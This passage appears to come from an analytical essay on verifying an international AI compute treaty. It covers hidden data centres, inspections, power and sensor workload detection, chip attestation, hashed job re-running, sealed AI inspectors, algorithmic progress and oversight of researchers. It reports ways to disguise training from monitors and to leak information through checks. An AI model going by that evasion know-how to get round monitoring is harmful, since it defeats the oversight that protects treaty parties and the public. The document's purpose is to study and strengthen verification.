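where c is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, about 4 million joules. With 200 megawatts of heat, a layer 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep, and a current of 0.17 metres per second, the rise is 0.3°C. That is no more than the natural variation of the sea surface, and coastal currents are usually faster. In still water, such as a lake or a sheltered inlet, the rise could be between 0.7 and 2.4°C, which a satellite might detect.

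Sound travels further than heat under water, and the transformers at such a site would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to hear them, usually inside the host's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the sensor could detect the sound without identifying its source.

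Building the site would be much harder to hide than running it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables the site would need. The site would also need frequent maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would do better to put the chips in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Monitors should probably worry more about those places, although nobody has analysed them in the same detail.

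### Inspectors and informants

Satellites and records can at best produce a list of suspicious sites, which inspectors then have to visit. These inspections would be easier than those for nuclear tests, because racks of servers and their cooling systems are obvious to anyone who gets inside, and nobody would have to drill for radioactive rock. But unlike the underground evidence of a bomb test, chips can be driven away in a lorry. The draft agreement therefore requires access within 24 hours and lets foreign officials search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

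The draft's procedure for approving an inspection is weaker than that of the 1996 test ban, under which no single country can block one. Any party may ask for an inspection, but the Executive Council must agree by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would be suspicious, but it would leave the other side with no evidence of what the building contained.

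The draft also allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country, the same number the United States first requested in 1960. If a country had 1,000 buildings with an unexplained power supply and one of them contained a hidden data centre, 20 random visits would have a 2% chance of finding it. Inspectors would need other evidence to shorten the list.

Chips may also be hidden inside a declared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking a building's design, so that nobody can add a secret room. The paper also points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal a project whose chip purchases left no trace.

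People may be the best source of information on small sites. The draft agreement would require governments to protect whistleblowers and offer asylum to those from other countries, and it rates these programmes as very useful for international checks on clusters of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic because a smaller site employs fewer people who could talk. Asylum also helps only informants who can leave the country, and a government running a secret project would probably choose its staff with that in mind.

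### Could a state hide a project large enough to matter?

People who think that covert projects would fail argue from the combination of these methods. A government would have to obtain thousands of chips that did not appear in anyone's accounts, power and cool them without attracting attention, and keep its staff silent for years. Suppose that supply records, satellites and informants each had a 50% chance of exposing the project in a given year. If these chances were independent, it would escape all three with a probability of

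$$0.5^3 = 12.5\%$$

and would have less than a 2% chance of lasting two years.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, and the chances are probably not independent. For example, a government that puts its chips in a mine with its own generator evades both satellites and power monitoring. It can also falsify its own register, which foreign inspectors would otherwise use to check everything else. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

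A much smaller site could break the draft agreement. In a year, 1,000 chips running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 13 times the agreement's limit and four times what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they considered dangerous with 2025 algorithms, so one such violation might do little harm. They admit it is hard to predict how well their measures would stop covert projects. If the measures worked badly, leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement.

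The difficulty of detection therefore depends largely on where the limit is set. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a cheat would need about 80,000 chips to exceed it within a year, and satellites could probably find a site of that size unless its owner took great trouble to hide it. But developers could then legally train models with a thousand times more computation than MIRI would allow. That limit is too high for anyone who thinks that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could already be dangerous.

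Scher and colleagues think that large secret government data centres probably do not exist yet but may appear once governments take advanced AI more seriously, which is a reason to count chips early. Their draft would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. They compare this schedule to the 1963 treaty's exemption for underground tests, but acknowledge that registering chips gradually gives states more opportunity to hide them.

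The 1963 treaty exempted underground tests, which were hard to detect, and still ended most of the fallout. An AI treaty could not permanently exempt whatever is hard to detect. If it exempted every cluster too small for satellites to find reliably, developers could legally keep sites of nearly 10,000 chips outside monitoring, and each site could complete a forbidden training run in about three days.

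## Checking what declared chips compute without exposing secrets

Once a government has declared a data centre, foreign monitors know where its chips are but still have to find out what they compute. Seismologists faced the same task after detecting an event, when they had to work out whether it was a bomb or an earthquake. It helped that a bomb makes weaker surface waves than an earthquake. A tester could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a cavity, but its signal still would not look like an earthquake's.

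It is harder to tell what AI chips are doing because the same hardware can do both permitted and forbidden work. An operator can use a cluster to answer customers' questions one week and to train a model the next. The operator also controls the software, so it can change how either job looks from outside.

Training leaves physical traces. To answer a question, the chips run a forward pass, in which data flows through the model from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then a weight update. A monitor can look for these extra stages, but a treaty may forbid only some training. MIRI's draft agreement allows a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP if inspectors approve it, and on a power meter that run looks exactly like the first part of a longer run that breaks the limit. In the MIRI working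 draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers a harder case, in which an operator runs an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The computation is then normal, and only the model's input and output text would show the violation.

### Reading the work from power and traffic

One approach is to infer what chips are computing from their power use. Monitors record the power that chips draw during known jobs, train a program to recognise the patterns, and apply it to the operator's chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cables feeding one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models or did one of 25 other kinds of work. The weight update was the most recognisable moment in training, because memory speed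 limits that stage and the chip's power use dips briefly.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' built-in sensors instead. These report power, temperature, memory use and six other readings once a second, without exposing code or data. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of Nvidia chip. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and then retrained their detection program to recognize them. But the operator's software reads the sensors, so it could report false values or replay readings from a harmless job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the sensors are tamper-proof. The monitors would own Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, but they would need access to the operator's hardware to install and guard it.

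A meter on the whole building's power supply would be easier to fit and protect. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down, so a simple search for one frequency fails. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches to track the drifting frequency. They found that two readings a second were enough, but tested this only on simulated data.

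Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector only from recordings of activity that an operator might declare, such as answering requests or standing idle, and set an alarm for anything that looked different. Kimpson used recordings of open and disguised training only to test the detector. Monitors who use this method do not have to guess how someone might disguise training.

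| Source | What it measured | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own sensors, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | 43% identified | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip, 10 million times a second | 97% accuracy | 48% identified for the worst model, or 98% with an extra rule | Counted in the 97% |
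| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a building | At least 96% detected in five minutes | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day | 1% per five minutes, 0.1% per day-long run |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip, 200,000 times a second | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | At least 99.9% | One in 8.8 hours |

The last row looks best partly because Kimpson did not test the disguise that worked best against the first two systems. The experiment also used only one small model, and the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours. Even so, one false alarm in 8.8 hours would mean about 1,000 a year per chip, and a data centre has thousands of chips. Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule also needs caution because they wrote it knowing which disguise it had to defeat.

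Disguising AI training makes it less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69%. In small training experiments, the disguise that best evaded Kimpson and colleagues' method needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. A cheat would therefore need about twice as many chips or twice as long, and both raise the risk of discovery. But about an eighth of the simulated runs with this disguise gave such a weak signal that the method would never have caught them, however long the monitoring lasted. The chance of detection therefore does not accumulate over time as it would over a series of independent nuclear tests.

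Power is a worse guide to how much the chips computed than to what kind of work they did. Over any period, the energy E that they use is

$$E = rC + E_0$$

where C is the number of operations, r the energy per operation and E₀ the energy the equipment uses regardless. If monitors knew r and E₀, they could calculate C. But r depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured values from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules for one format on Nvidia's A100. Monitors must allow for the higher figure, so an operator whose declared work costs the lower one has energy to spare for hidden work. In one trial the hidden work came to 41% of what the chip could have done in that format. The researchers' worst-case bound was 116%, because hidden work might use a faster format. They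 reduced the bound to 6% only by adding several conditions, among them that monitors can re-run the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed. Nobody yet has a deployable way to do the latter.

Monitors could also examine network traffic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that they could recognise frontier training by the number of chips working together, their steady use near full capacity and the pattern of messages between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites programs that used power, network and chip data to identify training in ten kinds of model with 95% accuracy, but warns that accuracy falls when a developer splits a run between cloud providers.

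All these methods depend on good reference recordings, much as yield estimates depended on calibration at each test site. Kimpson found that if training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor could miss hidden training completely. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working well. Inspectors would have to watch the operator make the recordings. They should then test the monitor periodically by running training themselves. These test jobs must resemble disguised training, since a compromised monitor may still catch undisguised training.

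### Letting the chips report on themselves

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it has run. It relies on hashes, which are short numbers calculated from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. As the chip starts up, it hashes each piece of software it loads and signs the list of hashes with the key. A monitor checks the signature with the matching public key, then compares the hashes with those of software that both sides have approved.

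Some of the technology for such checks is already on sale in recent AI chips, which support confidential computing. This shields data from the computer's owner while the chip works on it. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a developer and an outside evaluator can use it to run agreed code on a secret model and a secret set of test questions, and learn only the result. The board does not expect this protection to withstand attacks by every state.

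A list of approved programs also does not show how the operator used them, because the same program can run a legal training job or an illegal one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* therefore proposes meters on the chip that count its activity, and checks that establish specific facts about a job without revealing its code or data. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking the chips' reports to tamper-evident cameras and to records of who entered the building.

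The main obstacle is trust in the chip itself. China may suspect a hidden function in a chip designed by an American company, and the United States may suspect tampering with a chip that a Chinese operator has had for a year. Cankaya cites researchers who showed that a manufacturer could sabotage a circuit by changing only the traces of other elements in its silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged and is very hard to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The UN board quotes expert estimates of what chip-based verification between states would take, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

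Some researchers have looked for evidence that does not require a trustworthy chip. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, measured how long a chip takes to do set calculations and fetch data, because these times change when the chip is busy with something else. This can show that a chip is busy, but a monitor needs to know much more. Amodo, in *Memory Wipes*, used H200s to test a way to prove that a machine has kept nothing in its memory. The monitor sends enough random numbers to fill the memory and asks for them back. The machine can return them only if it has overwritten everything else. Amodo wants the process to take minutes. It found that users cannot see some details of the chips' memory, and it expects that a small part may be impossible to wipe.

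### Re-running a sample of jobs

Monitors can also ask the operator to declare every job and then repeat some of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, hash everything that enters or leaves the data centre.
2. The monitors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the monitors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data that matches them.
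4. A separate, secure cluster repeats those jobs and compares the results with the recorded ones.

The operator cannot rewrite the records afterwards, because altered data would have a different hash. If a fraction f of the jobs break the rules and the monitors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one violation is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

With f at 1%, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, whether the data centre ran ten thousand jobs or ten billion. Sampling therefore works well against an operator who has to break the rules often, for example by serving a banned model to many users, but badly against a single violation. If one job in a million is illegal, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding one.

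*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device for the first two steps. The monitors' equipment calculates the hashes and sends them out through an optical fibre. A simple glass splitter gives the operator a copy of the same light, so the operator can recalculate every hash and confirm that nothing else has left. Internet traffic also contains arbitrary numbers in which someone could hide a message. The device overwrites them with random numbers that the two sides choose together. Each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, so neither can control the outcome.

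Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, but they have published only a specification. The device is designed to stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out of the building, and does not directly stop the work. An operator who trained a forbidden model inside could not easily send it elsewhere, but could still use it on site to the extent that its outputs passed for those of a declared model.

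Honest jobs may also fail the comparison in the fourth step. Computers round after every operation, so the order of operations affects the answer. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. Chips add enormous numbers of terms in an order that depends on the hardware and on what else is running, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. In one test quoted in *DiFR* (2025), researchers turned off all deliberate randomness, gave a large model the same input 1,000 times, and got 80 different outputs.

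Researchers have tried several ways around this. *DiFR* compares many sampled outputs and looks for systematic differences, which random rounding would not produce. *TOPLOC* compares fingerprints of the values inside the model, built so that small rounding differences do not matter. In tests it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. *Hawkeye* (2026) is designed to reproduce a chip's rounding exactly. These are among the best results for any of the methods, but they come from work on dishonest or careless cloud providers. A provider that swaps in a smaller model to save money is a much less capable opponent than a government that can study the test in advance.

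Re-running a training job is harder because training can last for months, so monitors would have to repeat only a short stretch between two saved copies of the model. A verification cluster of 100 chips would need at least 100 hours to repeat one hour of work done on 10,000 chips.

### A sealed inspector

Repeating a job shows that the operator described it correctly, but someone still has to judge whether the treaty allows the job. A human inspector who read customers' questions and a company's training code would learn the secrets the operator wants to protect. Cankaya proposes having AI systems read this material inside a sealed room at the data centre and report only a verdict.

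Each side puts its own computer in the room, so neither has to trust the other's. The monitors send in requests over a one-way optical fibre. The operator then supplies the data, and both computers check it against the recorded hashes and repeat the job. An AI inspector on each computer reads the result and decides, for instance, whether the job was training and whether the model was on the approved list. A short message in an agreed format leaves the room only if the two verdicts match. The operator's equipment relays that message and controls when it goes out, so the monitors' computer cannot hide information in the timing.

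In this design, the operator keeps the old records, so the monitors can examine them again years later with better software. An operator who cheats therefore has to anticipate what that software might detect. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to work with chips that operators already own.

All of this is still at the design stage. The two AI inspectors will sometimes disagree about borderline cases, and Cankaya expects monitors to screen millions of jobs a day. If the inspectors disagreed about one job in a thousand, a million jobs a day would produce 1,000 disputes, each of which would delay a verdict and require an investigation. An operator could also write code or data intended to mislead the monitors' inspector. Developers could measure both problems before there is a treaty, using ordinary jobs and volunteers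 who act as cheating operators.

The other technical methods are also not yet ready for use between rival states. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, operators could probably get round them until research progresses substantially. IFP's shared test hardware, prize competitions and fully verifiable data centre are still recommendations.

### Sixty false alarms a year

Suppose that a country declares 5,000 clusters, that monitors check each of them once a month, and that a check wrongly flags an honest cluster one time in a thousand. The number of false alarms a year is then

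$$5{,}000 \times 12 \times 0.001 = 60$$

These numbers are invented, but the error rate is not pessimistic. Kimpson and colleagues set the same rate for a day of simulated power data. Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06% would produce more than 1,800 false alarms.

In 1962, by comparison, American experts expected that 10 to 15 seismic events of magnitude 4.75 or more would go unidentified in the Soviet Union each year. Including smaller events, they expected 50 to 75, and the two governments could not agree on how many of those to inspect. Sixty unexplained alarms a year would put AI monitors in a similar position. If one of the 5,000 clusters were being used to cheat and the monitors had an 87% chance of catching it that year, about one alarm in 70 would be genuine.

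A second check would reduce false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest clusters and its errors were independent of the first check's, both checks would wrongly flag the same cluster less than once a year. But that independence is doubtful, because a customer whose software sends requests at regular intervals can create a rhythm in power use like that of training, and two instruments that measure power may both pick it up. Re-running the job is a better second check because it does not depend on power.

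Monitors of declared chips have a large advantage over seismologists, who had no one to ask for the records of an earthquake. A data centre has logs, staff and stored data, so monitors can ask the operator to explain an alarm, then repeat the job, and send inspectors only to the few cases that remain unexplained. Kimpson compares this with nuclear safeguards, under which an anomaly starts an investigation but is not itself a violation.

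The operator of a data centre can also make innocent alarms more common until the monitors stop taking them seriously, whereas Moscow could not change the number of Soviet earthquakes. Cankaya points out that a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the monitors' software. A cheat can hide violations if the monitors excuse every failure as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every failure as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system together beforehand, learn which faults are common, and agree on what happens after an alarm. American accusations about Soviet yields in the 1980s lasted for years partly because the governments had not prepared in this way.

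### When reassurance reveals secrets

Those investigations require access, which reveals more than whether a state is complying. Daley takes this argument from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. A state wants to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war, so the rival has reason to refuse. The problem is worst when a state cannot monitor from outside, and when permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building.

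Vaynman and Tristan Volpe connect this with how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into the ordinary economy. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and serve no civilian purpose, so states can count them by satellite and learn little else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to go inside the plant to find out which, and may see valuable commercial processes there. Daley acknowledges that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks an inspection system partly for other reasons, such as disputes over export controls, but thinks the nature of the technology made agreement harder.

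A large data centre is almost as easy to find as a missile silo, but its contents are more like those of the factory with the fermenter. The same chips may serve customers, run lawful research and analyse intelligence. Records detailed enough to show that a training run stayed below a limit could also reveal where a country's computing is most vulnerable and which sites work for its armed forces.

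Attackers already use some of the same signals that monitors would. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier studies in which researchers recovered a model's structure and weights from a chip's physical emissions, or reconstructed users' text from the way a model divided its work. A fast probe beside every chip would work well for monitoring, but it could also be very effective for spying.

Daley goes further and argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose that monitors need at least an amount of access a_min to be satisfied, and that the other side will grant at most a_max. The two can agree only if

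$$a_{\min} \le a_{\max}$$

Better analysis lets monitors do their job with less data, which lowers a_min. It also lets them extract more secrets from the same data, which lowers a_max. Suppose monitors need records of 20% of jobs and the operator would allow 50%. New software might halve what the monitors need to 10%. If the operator now refuses to go above 8%, agreement becomes impossible. If the operator would still allow 30%, they can agree, but the range of acceptable terms has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 20.

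Daley describes this as a loop. A government that fears spying restricts access, so more uncertainty remains. Opponents of the agreement in the other country point to that uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which raises a_min again and makes the first government more afraid of spying. Advances in AI speed up the loop, because a government has to consider what its rival could learn from stored data using future AI systems as well as present ones. The logic is sound, but Daley offers no evidence that a_max usually falls faster than a_min. Whether it does depends on how much a monitoring system discloses, which engineers can change.

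### Designs that disclose less

The simplest way to protect secrets is to use the least revealing instrument that works. Gargiulo and Kulp's program lost little accuracy when they kept only one in every 256 of their measurements. In simulation, Kimpson and colleagues needed only two readings a second from a whole building, five million times fewer than the probe on a single chip took. A meter for the whole building would show when the site was busy, but probably reveal very little about the structure of the model being trained there. In exchange, governments would lose some ability to detect violations, because the hardest disguise was more difficult to detect with the building's meter.

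The hashing system and the sealed inspector go further by leaving the data with its owner. This partly answers Daley's worry about stored data, because the monitors would hold only hashes and verdicts. A verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" carries at most one bit. A dishonest inspector using a million verdicts a day would need about 22,000 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits). A dishonest device could also leak a bit by causing a fault, so Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

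Many strategic secrets contain much less data than a model. Whether a particular site works for the army is a single bit, and a few hundred bits could describe when a laboratory starts its large experiments. Limits on the volume of data do not protect such short secrets. The two sides would also have to fix the timing of checks and the wording of reports in advance, so that these depended only on compliance.

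Daley proposes a standard he calls filterability, under which the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than trust their promise to ignore everything else. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. It also would not limit what intelligence agencies could work out by combining the verdicts with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements.

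## Software: better algorithms, copied models and shifting thresholds

The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, agreed in 1974, still forbids the same explosions. A limit in FLOP restricts only the arithmetic used to build a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same arithmetic. Monitors could therefore locate every chip, check every workload and confirm that every party was within the limit, while legal models became as capable as the ones the treaty was meant to prevent.

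### What a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP allows after three years

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. It comes from better training methods and better data. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, then after t years a run of C operations achieves what used to take

$$C_{\text{old}} = C \, r^{\,t}$$

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after three years the 10²⁴ FLOP allowed by MIRI's draft agreement would be enough to train a model that would have needed 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at the start.

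Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also led by Ho, estimated about 6× per year with its main method, and about 10× by finding models that matched earlier ones with less computation. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16× to 60× for models from 2023 to 2025 and projected about 20× for the following year.

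The table applies these rates to the draft's limit. The last column is for a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that an owner may keep unregistered. Today, that cluster would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

| Yearly gain (r) | What 10²⁴ FLOP achieves after three years, in today's FLOP | Limit that would keep capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
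| 2, the low end of Epoch AI's range | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3, Ho's 2024 estimate | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 10, Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 43 hours |
| 20, MIRI's expectation | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |

The lower rows extend the trend to much smaller training runs than those researchers measured. The rates themselves are also poorly known. Researchers often pick a level of capability, list the models that reached it with less computation than any before, and see how quickly the requirement fell. Few models qualify, and developers often keep their training computation secret. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the computation. At that rate, the requirement would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year. Epoch AI discards such results, but it also reports an argument that one of Ho's own estimates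 could be up to nine times too fast.

MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures catching up with capabilities that another model already has. A developer who is behind can use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. A cheat who wanted a capability that no model yet had would have no model to distill. The fastest estimates therefore probably exaggerate how soon the limit would stop blocking new capabilities, but they are a fair guide to how soon someone could reproduce an existing model with little computation.

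### Gains that a training limit misses

Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. If efficiency normally improves threefold a year, that is nearly two years of progress at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats such jumps as a separate danger because the parties might get little warning.

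The latest large jump came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models did about as well as ordinary models trained with ten times the computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the top score on its index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model came out, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

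Some of that gain comes from extra training, which the draft agreement limits separately. The rest comes from computation when the model is used, which training limits don't cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these methods as improving a model after training. Ho's threefold rate covers only the first stage of training, so a tenfold gain from reasoning would come on top of it. After three years, a model within the legal limit might perform like one that once took 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, at least on tests where reasoning helps.

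Using models is getting cheaper as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year, not counting savings from cheaper hardware. At that rate, a hidden cluster of fixed size could do about 27 times as much work of the same quality after three years.

Stockpile stewardship let nuclear laboratories work without test explosions, but mainly to maintain existing designs. AI developers, by contrast, have built models much more capable than earlier ones without using more computation.

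### Research that fits on eight chips

A treaty could protect its limit by restricting research on better algorithms, but this research often needs little hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out from the original papers how much computation each had taken to develop. About half needed no more than eight H100 chips, and about half needed no more total computation than training GPT-2, a 2019 model.

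The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. One H100 could repeat those experiments in about 28 hours. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a full model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's training among chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

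These figures leave out failed experiments, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers often need further tests at scale. But the inventors had little reason to save computation, and might have managed with less if chips had been scarce. The computation required also grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took more than a negligible amount. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and research on that scale would be harder to hide.

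The test bans limited explosions but left laboratories free to design weapons, so verifiers did not need to know what physicists were working on. A halt to AI development could also prohibit research, including two people trying an idea on a computer in an office.

### Twenty-eight ways to check on researchers

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers this problem in the most detail. Scher, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft agreement, collected possible methods from arms control, other regulated fields and how AI research is done. He dropped the least promising and sorted the remaining 28 into four groups. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what declared chips do, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He ranked the methods within each group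 by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. He tested none of them, and five of the 28 are meant to prevent violations rather than detect them.

For secret projects, Scher rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work highest. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Probably only tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier research, so there are fairly few to watch. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would by itself reduce effort on it to between 1 and 10% of the earlier level, but calls this speculative.

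For declared companies, he prefers automated review, which works much like Cankaya's sealed inspector. An AI system would read a company's code and experiment records and report only possible violations. Inspectors would still have to check that the company had submitted all its code.

Another of his favourite checks is for inspectors to review the training methods used on all large declared clusters. A team with a small hidden cluster can invent a better algorithm, but may need far more chips to build a powerful model with it. It could not use the algorithm on a large declared cluster without revealing it to inspectors. The draft agreement contains a version of this check, a list of approved methods for medium-sized training runs. The check would not stop a team whose hidden cluster is already large enough to train the model.

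Scher acknowledges that some options are weak. A company's employees could sign statements that no forbidden research was under way, but this would not stop a competent cheat. Testing models for unexplained gains in ability requires access to them, so it cannot work on a secret model. Restricting chips to running approved models resembles the digital locks on films and music, which have a poor record. Polygraphs are unreliable, but he thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look.

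Polygraph errors could also harm the people being checked. If 20 out of 20,000 researchers were working on a secret project, a test that gave the right answer 90% of the time would catch 18 of them but also accuse about 2,000 innocent people. Those people could lose their careers or their liberty, whereas a false alarm at a test site led only to an awkward exchange of notes between governments.

Other methods would intrude on people never under suspicion. They include monitoring software on work computers, phone-free offices, review of papers before publication, and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He suggests protections such as having an official from the researcher's own country attend interviews and an international judge approve searches. Barnett and colleagues rate tracking key researchers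 as technically ready, so the main barriers to abuse would be legal and political.

MIRI's draft agreement acknowledges that a government could misuse the tracking of researchers, but argues that superintelligence built without a treaty might give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. This may persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon. It is much less reassuring to anyone who doubts that forecast, because researchers would certainly be monitored to prevent a danger that may not arise.

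Scher also leaves open which research a treaty would ban. Until negotiators decide, nobody can measure how often a human or automated reviewer would make mistakes. Nuclear negotiators had an easier boundary to draw because an underground explosion is a distinct event, whereas work on making a chatbot cheaper to run may also help someone train a more capable one.

Automation could undermine the whole approach. AI systems already do part of the development work at the leading companies. If they come to do most of it, a secret project will need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any staff who might reveal it. Automation would help at declared sites, because monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest part of the problem.

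### Copying a model takes minutes

Late detection of a nuclear test was often good enough, because a single test seldom changed the military balance and the tester still had to manufacture and deploy warheads. A trained model, by contrast, is ready to use, and its owner can copy it like any other file. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they would take about nine minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, or about a day over an ordinary home connection of 60 megabits per second. Destroying the data centre afterwards would not remove the copies. Barnett and colleagues therefore regard preventing the training of a dangerous model as one way to prevent its spread.

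Better algorithms also shorten the time available for a warning. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 29 days to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 26 hours three years later. Monthly inspections might interrupt the 29-day run but would probably miss the 26-hour one.

MIRI acknowledges a related weakness in its draft agreement. Countries could keep their chips, so a government that openly abandoned the treaty could start training at once. If the parties destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI chose the more permissive version so that people could keep using existing AI, and relied on verification and the threat of enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

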